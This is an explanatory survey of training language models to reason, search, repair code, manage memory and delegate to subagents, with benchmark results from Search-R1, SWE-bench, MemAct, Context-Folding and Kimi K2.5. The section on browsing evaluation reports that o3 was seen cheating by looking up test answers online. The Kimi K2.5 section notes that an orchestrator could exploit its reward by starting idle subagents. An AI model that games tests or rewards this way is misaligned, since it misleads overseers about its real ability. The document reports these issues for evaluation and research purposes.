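| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 samples) |

With 1,000 samples and a learned scoring function to rank them, o1 reached 93%. A version with further training in programming competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI had the system write many candidate programs and choose 50 to submit, partly by running them on test cases. This earned 213 points, while submitting 50 at random would have earned about 156. Selection by outside software accounted for more than a quarter of the final score, even though the model had learned to check its own work.

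### Whether "think step by step" still helps

If training has moved reasoning into the weights, a prompt that requests it should add little. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) roughly supports this. Telling reasoning models to think step by step improved accuracy only marginally, if at all, and made responses take 20–80% longer. The newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) gives the report's gains as 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

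Models without dedicated reasoning training gained a little on average from being told to reason in writing, but their answers became more variable, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Many of these models now reason in writing unprompted, and the instruction changed little for them. Ordinary training on worked solutions can have a similar effect to reinforcement learning, so a prompt's failure to help doesn't prove that reinforcement learning replaced it.

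In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting had strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere.

Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, can now make results worse. DeepSeek reports that putting examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's performance, and advises users to describe only the problem and the required output format. The main choice still made outside the model is how much the model should reason. The 2026 newsletter describes effort as "a dial", and OpenAI was already listing an effort setting with its reasoning models' published scores in 2025.

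### Early attempts to train tool use

Training a model to use tools is older than ReAct. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to imitate people looking up answers to questions. A second model learned from human comparisons which answers people preferred. OpenAI got its best results by having the first model write many answers and the second pick one, so those results still depended on a selection step outside the trained policy.

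Toolformer, which Meta published in 2023, avoided the need for most human demonstrations. A language model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, such as a calculator call before a percentage. A program executed the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. The model then trained on the text with those calls included. This taught it when a tool helps to continue a sentence, which can differ from when a tool helps to finish a task. Toolformer also could not chain calls or refine a search after seeing the results.

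Most developers in 2023 and 2024 described tools in the prompt rather than training the model to use them. Sang and colleagues describe a progression from single prompted function calls to loops such as ReAct, in which a prompt still set the pattern of alternating reasoning and tool calls.

The shortage of good demonstrations also limited the earlier methods, according to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). Another obstacle is that ordinary training works backwards through a chain of calculations to find how each weight affected the result, and it cannot do this through a search engine. Reinforcement learning needs only the final score and the probabilities of the model's own tokens, so it doesn't have to work backwards through the search engine.

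### Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to search from outcome rewards alone. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. For each size they trained both the base version and the "instruct" version, which had already learned to follow instructions. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query.

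A short prompt told the model to reason whenever it received new information, to search if it lacked knowledge, and to search as many times as it wanted. When the model finished writing a query between two markers, the program paused it, ran the search and inserted the retrieved passages. If the model wrote neither a query nor an answer, the program added a sentence telling it to rethink. The run ended when the model answered or reached a limit on the number of actions. This thin scaffold left the model to decide whether to search, what to search for and, within that limit, when to stop.

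The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model got no credit for searching, for good queries or for following the format. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the model was tested on those two datasets and five others. The main experiments used PPO.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1% |
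| Prompted search (Search-o1) | 20.6% |
| Prompted search alternating with reasoning (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| One automatic search before answering | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search, instruct version | 27.1% |
| Search-R1, instruct version | 38.5% |
| Search-R1, base version | 43.1% |

Jin and colleagues report a 41% relative improvement, comparing the trained base version to the instruct version with one automatic search. A stricter comparison, which uses the instruct version on both sides, shows a gain of 8.1 percentage points, or about 27% relative.

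Even that gain may not come entirely from better searching. Reinforcement learning without any search raised the score by 9 points over direct answers, perhaps partly because the model learned to give short answers in the form that exact-match scoring rewards. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning while a program did one automatic search for it. Including one would have shown how much the freedom to search helped.

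The results on individual datasets help show whether the model learned to search better or only to phrase answers better. On the three datasets whose questions mostly need a single fact, the trained instruct version beat one automatic search by an average of 2.5 points. On the four whose questions need several facts in sequence, it won by about 12 points. Learning to phrase answers should help with both kinds of question, while learning to search again after reading the first results should help mainly with the second. The number of searches also rose during training.

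Searching repeatedly gives the trained model an advantage over a single automatic search, because it uses more computation and has more passages to read. But both prompted methods could also search repeatedly, and they did worse than the single search, so the ability to search again was not enough without training in how to use it.

The smaller model shows that this can fail. After training, the 3-billion-weight base version averaged 30.3%, ahead of the 27.0% for one automatic search. But on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, it scored only 8.8%, while the prompted instruct version scored 32.0%. The result also depended on the algorithm. Replacing PPO with GRPO lowered the larger base version's score from 43.1% to 35.0%, and the reward collapsed when GRPO training ran too long.

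*ReSearch* (2025), released the same month, also used GRPO to train models to combine reasoning and search, without demonstrations of reasoning steps.

### Research agents

Search-R1 looked up short answers in a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while commercial research agents browse the live web for many minutes and write long reports. Google released the first one called Deep Research in December 2024. Sang and colleagues describe its early versions as a carefully engineered pipeline that managed rounds of searching and the writing of the final report.

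OpenAI released its own version two months later. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company trained a version of o3 end to end, applying reinforcement learning to whole research tasks rather than to separate planning, searching and writing modules. *Deep research*, OpenAI's safety document for the system, lists searching, clicking, scrolling, reading files and running Python code among the skills the model learned this way. Some training tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with grading criteria. Another reasoning model did the grading.

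Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, gave their reasons in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They described reinforcement learning on top of existing models as a critical part of building the most powerful agents, because it optimises the whole system for the task people want done.

OpenAI's figures for deep research don't show how much the training contributed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% and o1 scored 9.1%. But deep research had a browser, Python and a newer underlying model, and OpenAI did not report a score for that model with the same tools before the additional training. Deep research's success rate on internal tasks also rose with the number of tool calls it could make, so computation at answer time mattered here too.

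On GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that require browsing and other tools, the previous best system averaged 63.6%. Deep research scored 67.4% with one attempt and 72.6% with a vote over 64 attempts. Its lead was much smaller here, where the competing systems could also use tools.

Commenters in *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how to read the exam result. One suggested that tool access might explain most of the difference. Another replied that testing the model without tools would be irrelevant or misleading, because the training was meant to teach tool use. Without tools, this commenter added, the model might even do worse than the o3 model it came from. If the second commenter is right, a test without tools can't isolate the effect of training. A better test would give the model the same tools before and after training.

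The Chinese company Moonshot AI came closer to that in June 2025. Its *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that an internal model went from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, "almost entirely" through end-to-end reinforcement learning. Because the starting model was the same, one of the doubts about OpenAI's result does not apply here. However, Moonshot does not say whether the 8.6% was measured with tools.

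That omission matters because access to tools can raise a model's score considerably. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a later Moonshot model scored 22.3% on the exam without tools and 44.9% with them. Different organisations measured the two figures, so the gap is approximate. If Kimi-Researcher's starting score also came without tools, some of its 18-point rise came from switching them on.

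Kimi-Researcher had a search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code, and averaged 23 reasoning steps per task. Moonshot designed many of the training tasks to be impossible or very inefficient to solve without a particular tool, which pushed the model to learn when to use each one.

The reward depended on the final answer, with a discount for long runs. In a successful run of T steps, step *i* received

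r × γᵀ⁻ⁱ

where r is the outcome reward and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a value chosen here for illustration, the first step of a successful 10-step run gets 0.63 of the reward, and the first step of a successful 40-step run gets only 0.14. The training thus favours early choices that lead to short solutions, without anyone specifying what those choices should be.

Moonshot criticises hand-built workflows because they are tied to a particular model version and need manual updates whenever the model or its environment changes. Yet its formal description of the agent includes a separate context manager, which assembles what the model sees at the next step. An agent could fill its context window within 10 rounds without a context manager, but could run for more than 50 with one. Training had moved the choice of searches into the model, but the agent still depended on external software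 for long runs.

### Tools inside the chain of thought

In April 2025 OpenAI combined trained reasoning and trained tool use in a general-purpose model. It used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini "not just how to use tools, but to reason about when to use them" (OpenAI, 2025). A ReAct prompt made a model alternate between thoughts and actions without any training in that pattern, whereas o3 makes tool calls within a chain of thought trained by reinforcement learning.

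When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with the previous year's, the model can search for utility data, write Python code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. It can also search again if the first results don't help. In the accompanying safety document, OpenAI gives the example of cropping or transforming an image while reasoning.

Under this arrangement, the scaffold still has to execute each tool call, but it also has to preserve the model's reasoning from before the call. OpenAI's API supports this, and OpenAI says it improves performance. If a developer's loop returns only the tool's output, the model has to continue without the reasoning that led to the call.

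The effect of training is again hard to isolate, because OpenAI increased computation about tenfold both for training o3 and for its reasoning at answer time. OpenAI reports that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and response time, which suggests that longer thinking was not the only cause. But this comparison does not separate the additional training from any improvement in the base model. With Python, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, but OpenAI warns against comparing this with scores from models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

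Browsing also complicates evaluation, because a model can find the answers to a test online. When OpenAI measured o3's scores with browsing, it blocked websites where it had seen the model cheat. It also had another model check every attempt for signs of a leaked answer, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong. For deep research, it had already blocked several sites that carried the answers to GAIA. Changing a permission in the scaffold, such as which websites the agent may open, can therefore change a model's score even when its weights stay the same.

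Models trained this way now work for much longer without a script. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human intervention, with reasoning between them. Its 2026 successor, Kimi K2.6, does similar work, mainly on software. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* describes it as designed to plan, write, test and debug code in a loop that can last for days.

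## Coding agents, from fixed pipelines to a shell and a loop

Software repair allows a closer comparison than web research, because developers have tried scripted pipelines and free-running agents on the same benchmark, SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each selected pull request resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. It does not get the tests for the fix. A program applies the patch and runs those tests, along with a median of 51 others that check whether existing features still work.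 A task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

The human fixes changed an average of 33 lines, so the agent has to find a few relevant lines in a very large project. In the 2023 experiments, a search program picked the files and the model wrote a patch in one reply. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Even when it was given exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved only 4.8%, so it struggled with the repair as well as the search.

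Most later results use a smaller set of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 relatively self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024, has 500 that human reviewers judged to be clear and solvable. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

### Two designs from 2024

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) kept the ReAct loop and gave the model an ordinary shell with extra commands designed for language models. A search command returned at most 50 results and suggested a narrower query if there were more. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines but rejected edits that introduced certain errors, such as invalid syntax. The scaffold also shortened each command output to one line, except for the last five.

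With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full benchmark and 18.0% of Lite. The same model with only a shell resolved 11.0% of Lite, or 7.3% if the prompt contained no worked example. SWE-agent's Lite score fell from 18.0% to 12.0% when its search command showed matches one at a time, which was worse than the 15.7% it reached with no search command. The model tended to page through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

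Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that models were not yet good enough to choose their own steps, since one mistake could derail a run of 30 or 40 turns. Agentless works much like the scripted agent in the discount example:

1. The model reads the project's list of files and picks suspicious ones. The program combines these with the results of a text-similarity search and keeps three. The model then narrows the location down to functions and lines.
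2. The model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program keeps the most common one that does. It filters the patches with this test and the project's existing tests, then submits the most common patch that remains.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent resolved 18% to 23%, depending on the model, and cost at least $1.62 per issue. The weakest part of Agentless was its test writing. It produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed when the correct human fix was applied. If no patch passed the new test, Agentless used only the existing tests.

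The pipeline's advantage shrank with better models. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which GPT-4o scored 38.8% on Verified with Agentless and 23.2% with SWE-agent. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8% in the pipeline and 49.0% as a free-running agent. The pipeline could choose among 40 patches and the agent had one attempt, but an agent's attempt involves many more steps than a single pass through the pipeline.

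### Training the steps of a pipeline

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model to write the repair, one step of such a pipeline. The prompt contained the issue and the full text of the relevant files. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the patch matched the human one. This let them train on public pull requests without running any code, but a correct fix scores low if it looks different from the human version.

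The trained model resolved 41.0% of Verified in a simplified version of Agentless that generated 500 patches per issue. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files and one attempt at each repair. The original Llama resolved 5.4%, a version trained by imitation 29.6%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 34.8%. The original formatted its edits correctly 12.2% of the time, compared with more than 95% for both trained versions, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the edit format.

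Under this training, the program still decided the order of work. Wei and colleagues list the pipeline's "external structure" as a limitation because it prevents the model from learning from the results of its actions. As late as December 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade* described reinforcement learning on the repair step of another simplified Agentless pipeline.

Kimi-Dev, a Moonshot AI model with 72 billion weights, moved from working in a fixed pipeline to working as a free-running agent. Moonshot started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it on about 150 billion tokens, including GitHub issues and code changes. It then trained the model to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and finally used reinforcement learning to improve its bug fixing and test writing. A fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the real tests, and a test earned the same reward if it failed on the faulty code and passed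 with the human fix. Moonshot left finding the right files out of the reinforcement learning because the model already did this well.

In the pipeline, Kimi-Dev resolved 48.0% of Verified with one patch and one test per issue, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Moonshot then trained it to imitate 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent, with no further reinforcement learning. It then resolved 48.6% as a free-running agent in a single attempt, about the same as its single-patch score in the pipeline.

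Yang and colleagues tested whether the pipeline training had helped by training the original Qwen model on the same recorded runs. Kimi-Dev needed about 100 of them to match the best result the original reached with up to 5,016. It also kept resolving more tasks as the turn limit rose past 70, while the original's gains tailed off at around 50.

Reinforcement learning may have contributed little to this head start. A version with only the first stage of training, on GitHub data, performed about as well after imitating 200 runs. Before imitating any runs, the version with reinforcement learning did worse in SWE-agent than the version from just before that stage, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's format. Kimi-Dev learned to find and repair bugs through pipeline training, but it learned to decide the order of its own steps largely by imitating Claude.

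### Training on whole repair runs

DeepSWE, an open model from 2025 with 32 billion weights, was trained with reinforcement learning as a free-running agent. (The 2026 benchmark that Xiaomi used is also called DeepSWE.) The model resolved 42.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified using OpenHands, an open scaffold. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training often becomes unstable or collapses when runs exceed a few dozen steps.

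Results from Kuaishou's smaller *Klear-AgentForge* model separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, resolved 8.0% of Verified. Kuaishou's version resolved 38.2% after imitation and 40.4% after reinforcement learning on software tasks. Its validation score began to fall after about 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's far larger training run produced a much bigger gain on another benchmark, so the small gain here may be due more to this model and its training than to reinforcement learning itself.

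| Model | Weights | Setting on SWE-bench Verified | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 after SWE-RL | 70 billion | Pipeline, 500 patches | 41.0% |
| Kimi-Dev | 72 billion | Pipeline, 1 patch | 48.0% |
| Kimi-Dev | 72 billion | Pipeline, 40 patches | 60.4% |
| Kimi-Dev after imitating agent runs | 72 billion | Free-running, 1 attempt | 48.6% |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | Free-running, 1 attempt | 42.2% |
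| Klear-AgentForge, software version | 8 billion | Free-running, 1 attempt | 40.4% |

### A hundred lines and a shell

The SWE-agent team later built a much simpler agent, mini-swe-agent, to test how much of its earlier tooling was still needed. The core is about 100 lines of Python, and the only tool is a shell. Each command runs independently, and the program adds every command and its result to the history in full. The developers report a score of more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that a useful agent no longer needs much of the special tooling they emphasised in 2024.

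Results for the same model with and without SWE-agent's special commands partly support them. The Claude scores below come from *Klear-AgentForge*, with mini-SWE-agent as the shell-only scaffold. The GPT-4 Turbo scores come from the original SWE-agent experiments, which used an older shell-only agent.

| Model | Task set | Shell only | SWE-agent | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 11.0% | 18.0% | 64% |
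| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 52.8% | 62.4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 64.9% | 66.6% | 3% |

The special commands still added almost 10 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but less than 2 for Claude Sonnet 4, released a few months later. Because replacing several lines at once is awkward with standard shell commands, Kuaishou gave mini-SWE-agent a tool that swaps one piece of text for another. With this tool, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose to 67.0%, slightly above its SWE-agent result, and its average run fell from 79 turns to 67. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tool closed less than a fifth of the gap between its mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent scores.

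SWE-bench now has a leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences between scaffolds do not obscure differences between models. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's text, but version 2 uses the model's tool-calling format, and the maintainers warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

### Flawed and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value for comparing the best models. The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, recent gains increasingly reflect models having seen the benchmark during training. A model that has seen a task may know details that the tests require but the issue leaves out.

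OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so an agent could solve every task correctly and still score well below 100%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. If so, a model that passed every sound task would still need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

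Newer benchmarks use previously unpublished tasks. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks written from scratch, with hand-written checks of what the software does. According to the research group Epoch AI, all the benchmark's current results come from mini-SWE-agent, so a shell and a loop have become standard even for long tasks.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks, 76 of them private. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, and the grader gives partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while the other five models scored between 32% and 47%. On 80 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose tasks that are hard for current models, so these scores are not comparable with those on SWE-bench. All the models ran in the same scaffold, but each used its own developer's tool interface, a compromise between a generic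 scaffold and a native one.

### Other reasons a thin scaffold may now be enough

The best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% to about 80% while scaffolds first grew more elaborate and then, in mini-SWE-agent's case, shrank to a loop. McAteer reads this history as models absorbing the scaffold into their weights, but also argues that agents became useful because models and scaffolds improved together. He quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, who found the cause of agents' sudden improvement in late 2025 "a little hard to pin down" because the scaffolds, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed.

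A thin scaffold could therefore outscore an older, thicker one for reasons other than internalisation. A better base model may write the correct fix at the first attempt and so need a retry rule less. A longer context window makes shortening old outputs less important, even if the model has learned nothing new about managing its memory. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues developed SWE-agent's commands for GPT-4 Turbo, so the commands may suit later models less well. Benchmark tasks that leak into training data raise scores in any scaffold. Developers also increasingly train models inside scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which may teach the models to work well with a shell in particular.

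A cleaner test would run one model before and after training, with both the thick and the thin scaffold each time. If training had taught the model to do what the thick scaffold does, the gap between the two scores should narrow. The gap did narrow between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, but those are different models. The SWE-RL experiment compared a model before and after training, but only inside a pipeline. Kimi-Dev ran in both a pipeline and a free-running scaffold, but Moonshot trained it further between the two runs.

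## Memory and delegation handled by the model

Mini-SWE-agent keeps every command and result in the model's history. That works for a typical repair task, but a longer task can overflow the context window, and then some of the history has to be removed. Until recently, a program outside the model usually decided what to remove. Programs also decided how to split a job among several agents. Developers have since trained models to make both kinds of decision, and the benefit varies a lot from task to task.

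### What the older rules lose

Each of the scaffold's usual memory rules has a weakness. A sliding window keeps only the newest text. A summary triggered by a token limit can interrupt a line of reasoning, and it has to be written before it is clear which details will matter 50 steps later. A database keeps the details, but retrieval can fail to find them, as happened when the scripted agent's retriever ranked the invoicing code ninth.

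*Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu et al., 2025) tested these rules on Qwen2.5-14B. Some tasks consisted of one question that needed several linked facts, while others bundled two to eight independent questions into one run. On the single questions, a sliding window lowered average accuracy from 42.1% to 37.3%, and adding a summary raised it to 42.6%. On the bundles, the window alone raised accuracy from 44.4% to 49.5%, probably because an agent that has answered one question no longer needs the pages it used. A fixed rule like this removes text whether or not the agent still needs it. A-MEM, a database of linked notes, did worse than no memory management on both kinds of task.

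A newer external design uses a second model for the checking. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a memory agent reads the latest steps at fixed intervals and keeps notes on requirements, failed attempts and open subgoals. It alone decides what to record and whether to insert a reminder into the acting model's context.

### Forgetting as a trained action

MemAct, the method in *Memory as Action*, gives the acting model an extra action for editing its own history. The history H is a list of records, each with an action, its result and an ID. The model writes a set of IDs, I, and a note, and the program computes

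H_new = {records in H whose ID is not in I} + note

Suppose an agent must find out which of two novelists was born first. After three searches, it has one novelist's birth date and a lot of irrelevant text. It deletes records 1 to 3 and writes a note giving the date and the remaining question. The note becomes a record with its own ID, so the agent can delete it later.

Prompting did not produce this behaviour reliably. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to use the action, repeated it needlessly or lost track after an edit. Zhang, Shu and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 generate demonstrations with reminders that suggested the action at 8,000 tokens of context and ordered it at 16,000. They kept the runs with correct answers, removed the reminders and trained Qwen2.5 to imitate the resulting transcripts, much as in context distillation.

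In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a run earned 1 for success, −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 for any other failure. GRPO uses these rewards to train decisions about forgetting by comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose five attempts earn 1, 1, 0, 0 and −0.1. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is about 0.51, which gives advantages of +1.22, +1.22, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.95. Each advantage applies to all the tokens the model wrote in that attempt, including the IDs it chose to delete and the words of its notes. If the successful attempts recorded the birth date and a failed one deleted it, training makes recording the date more likely. A sensible deletion in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage.

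Deleting text also complicates the training update. Training normally treats a whole attempt as one growing text, but after an edit the model works from a shorter history. As with compaction, the training program starts a new segment at every edit, beginning with the edited history, and gives all segments the attempt's advantage. Masking the deleted text would not be enough, because that text has already influenced the model's internal record of the text that follows it.

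*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of instability. A summary determines what the agent sees afterwards, so every change in how the model summarises also changes the situations it learns from. Its method calculates the loss for summaries separately from that for other actions.

MemAct trained on bundles of up to three questions and still did well on bundles of eight. All rows below except the last use Qwen2.5-14B.

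| Method | Average on bundles | Eight-question bundles | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory management | 44.4% | 37.8% | 65,000 |
| Sliding window | 49.5% | 47.5% | 38,000 |
| Window with summaries | 50.1% | 47.1% | 41,000 |
| Search-R1 method, no memory edits | 51.4% | 39.3% | 193,000 |
| MEM1, compression at every step | 43.5% | 29.3% | 50,000 |
| MemAct, imitation only | 55.3% | 49.3% | 94,000 |
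| MemAct, imitation and reinforcement learning | 59.1% | 54.3% | 82,000 |
| The same, with an edit forced every five turns | 58.2% | 51.6% | 70,000 |
| Qwen3-235B, full history | 53.1% | 48.9% | 167,000 |

The most useful comparison in the table is with Search-R1, which had the same training pipeline but no memory action. On tasks with eight questions, MemAct beat it by 15 percentage points and used far fewer tokens. On single questions, the two scored about the same, at 53.7% and 53.5%.

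Learning when to forget contributed little. A fixed schedule scored within a point of the learned one on average. It did slightly better on two-question bundles but was 2.7 points worse on eight-question bundles. MEM1, another trained method, which has to compress its state at every step, did much worse. That comparison may be unfair, because MEM1 seems to have been trained with reinforcement learning but without the imitation stage.

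The model also learned habits that no one had specified. The 14-billion-parameter version tended to remove about two records at a time while working on a question, and about six after finishing it. Zhang, Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can delete something that only becomes relevant later, and that the system can't recover the original.

### Forgetting at the end of a subtask

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) describes a model that chooses in advance which work to drop from its context. A "branch" action opens a temporary context for a subtask, such as finding the function that causes a bug. A "return" action closes that context, removes the steps taken in it and leaves a short message in the main context.

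Researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, on web-research questions and software repair. When they rewarded only the outcome, its answers improved but its folding got worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed document collection, the average main context grew from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens, and the share of runs that finished within the limit fell from 80.6% to 73.8%. The model often did work that used many tokens in the main context, or carried on with other work inside a branch.

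Their solution was to add penalties during the task. The advantage of token *t* in attempt *i* becomes

Aᵢₜ = (clip(Rᵢ + Qᵢₜ, 0, 1) − mean) / standard deviation

where Rᵢ is the outcome reward, 1 or 0, and Qᵢₜ is the penalty. Q is −1 for tokens in the main context once it exceeds half its limit, except in turns that open a branch. It is −0.2 throughout a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by another model, and −1 for a failed tool call. If half the attempts succeed, a token in a successful attempt normally has an advantage of +1. A straying branch lowers that to +0.6, and an overfull main context lowers it to −1. The penalties have no effect in failed attempts, because the clip function stops the sum from going below 0.

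| Seed-OSS-36B | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, 327,000-token window, trained | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Automatic summaries, 32,000-token window, trained | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, 32,000-token window, before reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, outcome reward only | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Folding performed at least as well as keeping the full history in a window ten times as large. It answered 12 more of the 150 questions on BrowseComp-Plus but solved only three more of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench, so for software repair the benefit is mainly a smaller context.

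### Compaction in a commercial model

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) described the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. When a Codex session nears its context limit, the model prunes its history, keeps what matters most and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished. OpenAI reports that the model has worked on a single task for more than 24 hours.

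The new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. But it also ran at a higher reasoning effort, and OpenAI published neither the reward it used to train compaction nor a score without compaction. These results therefore can't show how much the trained compaction contributed.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the same model in several scaffolds. In METR's own scaffold, the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes. In Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for the model, the estimated task length was under an hour. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. The task sets differed, and METR had spent much less effort on the compaction scaffold, but it found no sign that compaction or Codex would have raised its main result.

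### From hand-drawn teams to a trained orchestrator

A branch in Context-Folding is already a form of delegation, although only one branch runs at a time. Developers had long built teams of agents by hand. CrewAI, listed in *AgentJet* (2026), is a 2023 framework for "role-playing, autonomous AI agents". A developer might write separate prompts for a researcher, a writer and a critic, and fix the order in which they work.

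Later scaffolds give the model more choice. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the main agent decides when to start a subagent, but people defined the specialised roles, such as planner and code explorer, and chose the tools for each. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) lets an orchestrating model create tasks, but the program assigns each subagent its role and tools. The program also caps the number of subagents at 16 and withholds the tool for sending the final report until a later stage.

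Moonshot AI trained the delegation itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can create subagents and hand them tasks. Reinforcement learning changed only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports like any other tool output. This avoids part of the credit problem, since a correct final answer does not prove that every subagent did well. The reward was

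r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator otherwise tends to settle into doing everything itself. The orchestrator could exploit this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term scores the result of the whole task. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only the last term.

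Moonshot also limited runs by their critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

S is the number of steps that the orchestrator or subagent *i* takes in stage *t*. Suppose a search needs 60 steps and the orchestrator spends one step dividing it among three subagents. If they take 5, 5 and 50 steps, the total is 51 critical steps. An even split lowers the total to 21, and adding idle subagents does not reduce it further. The training tasks were hard for a single agent to finish within its limits, but their prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel.

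| Kimi K2.5 | BrowseComp | WideSearch | Internal swarm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% | 72.7% | 41.6% |
| One agent that discards its history on overflow | 74.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 78.4% | 79.0% | 58.3% |

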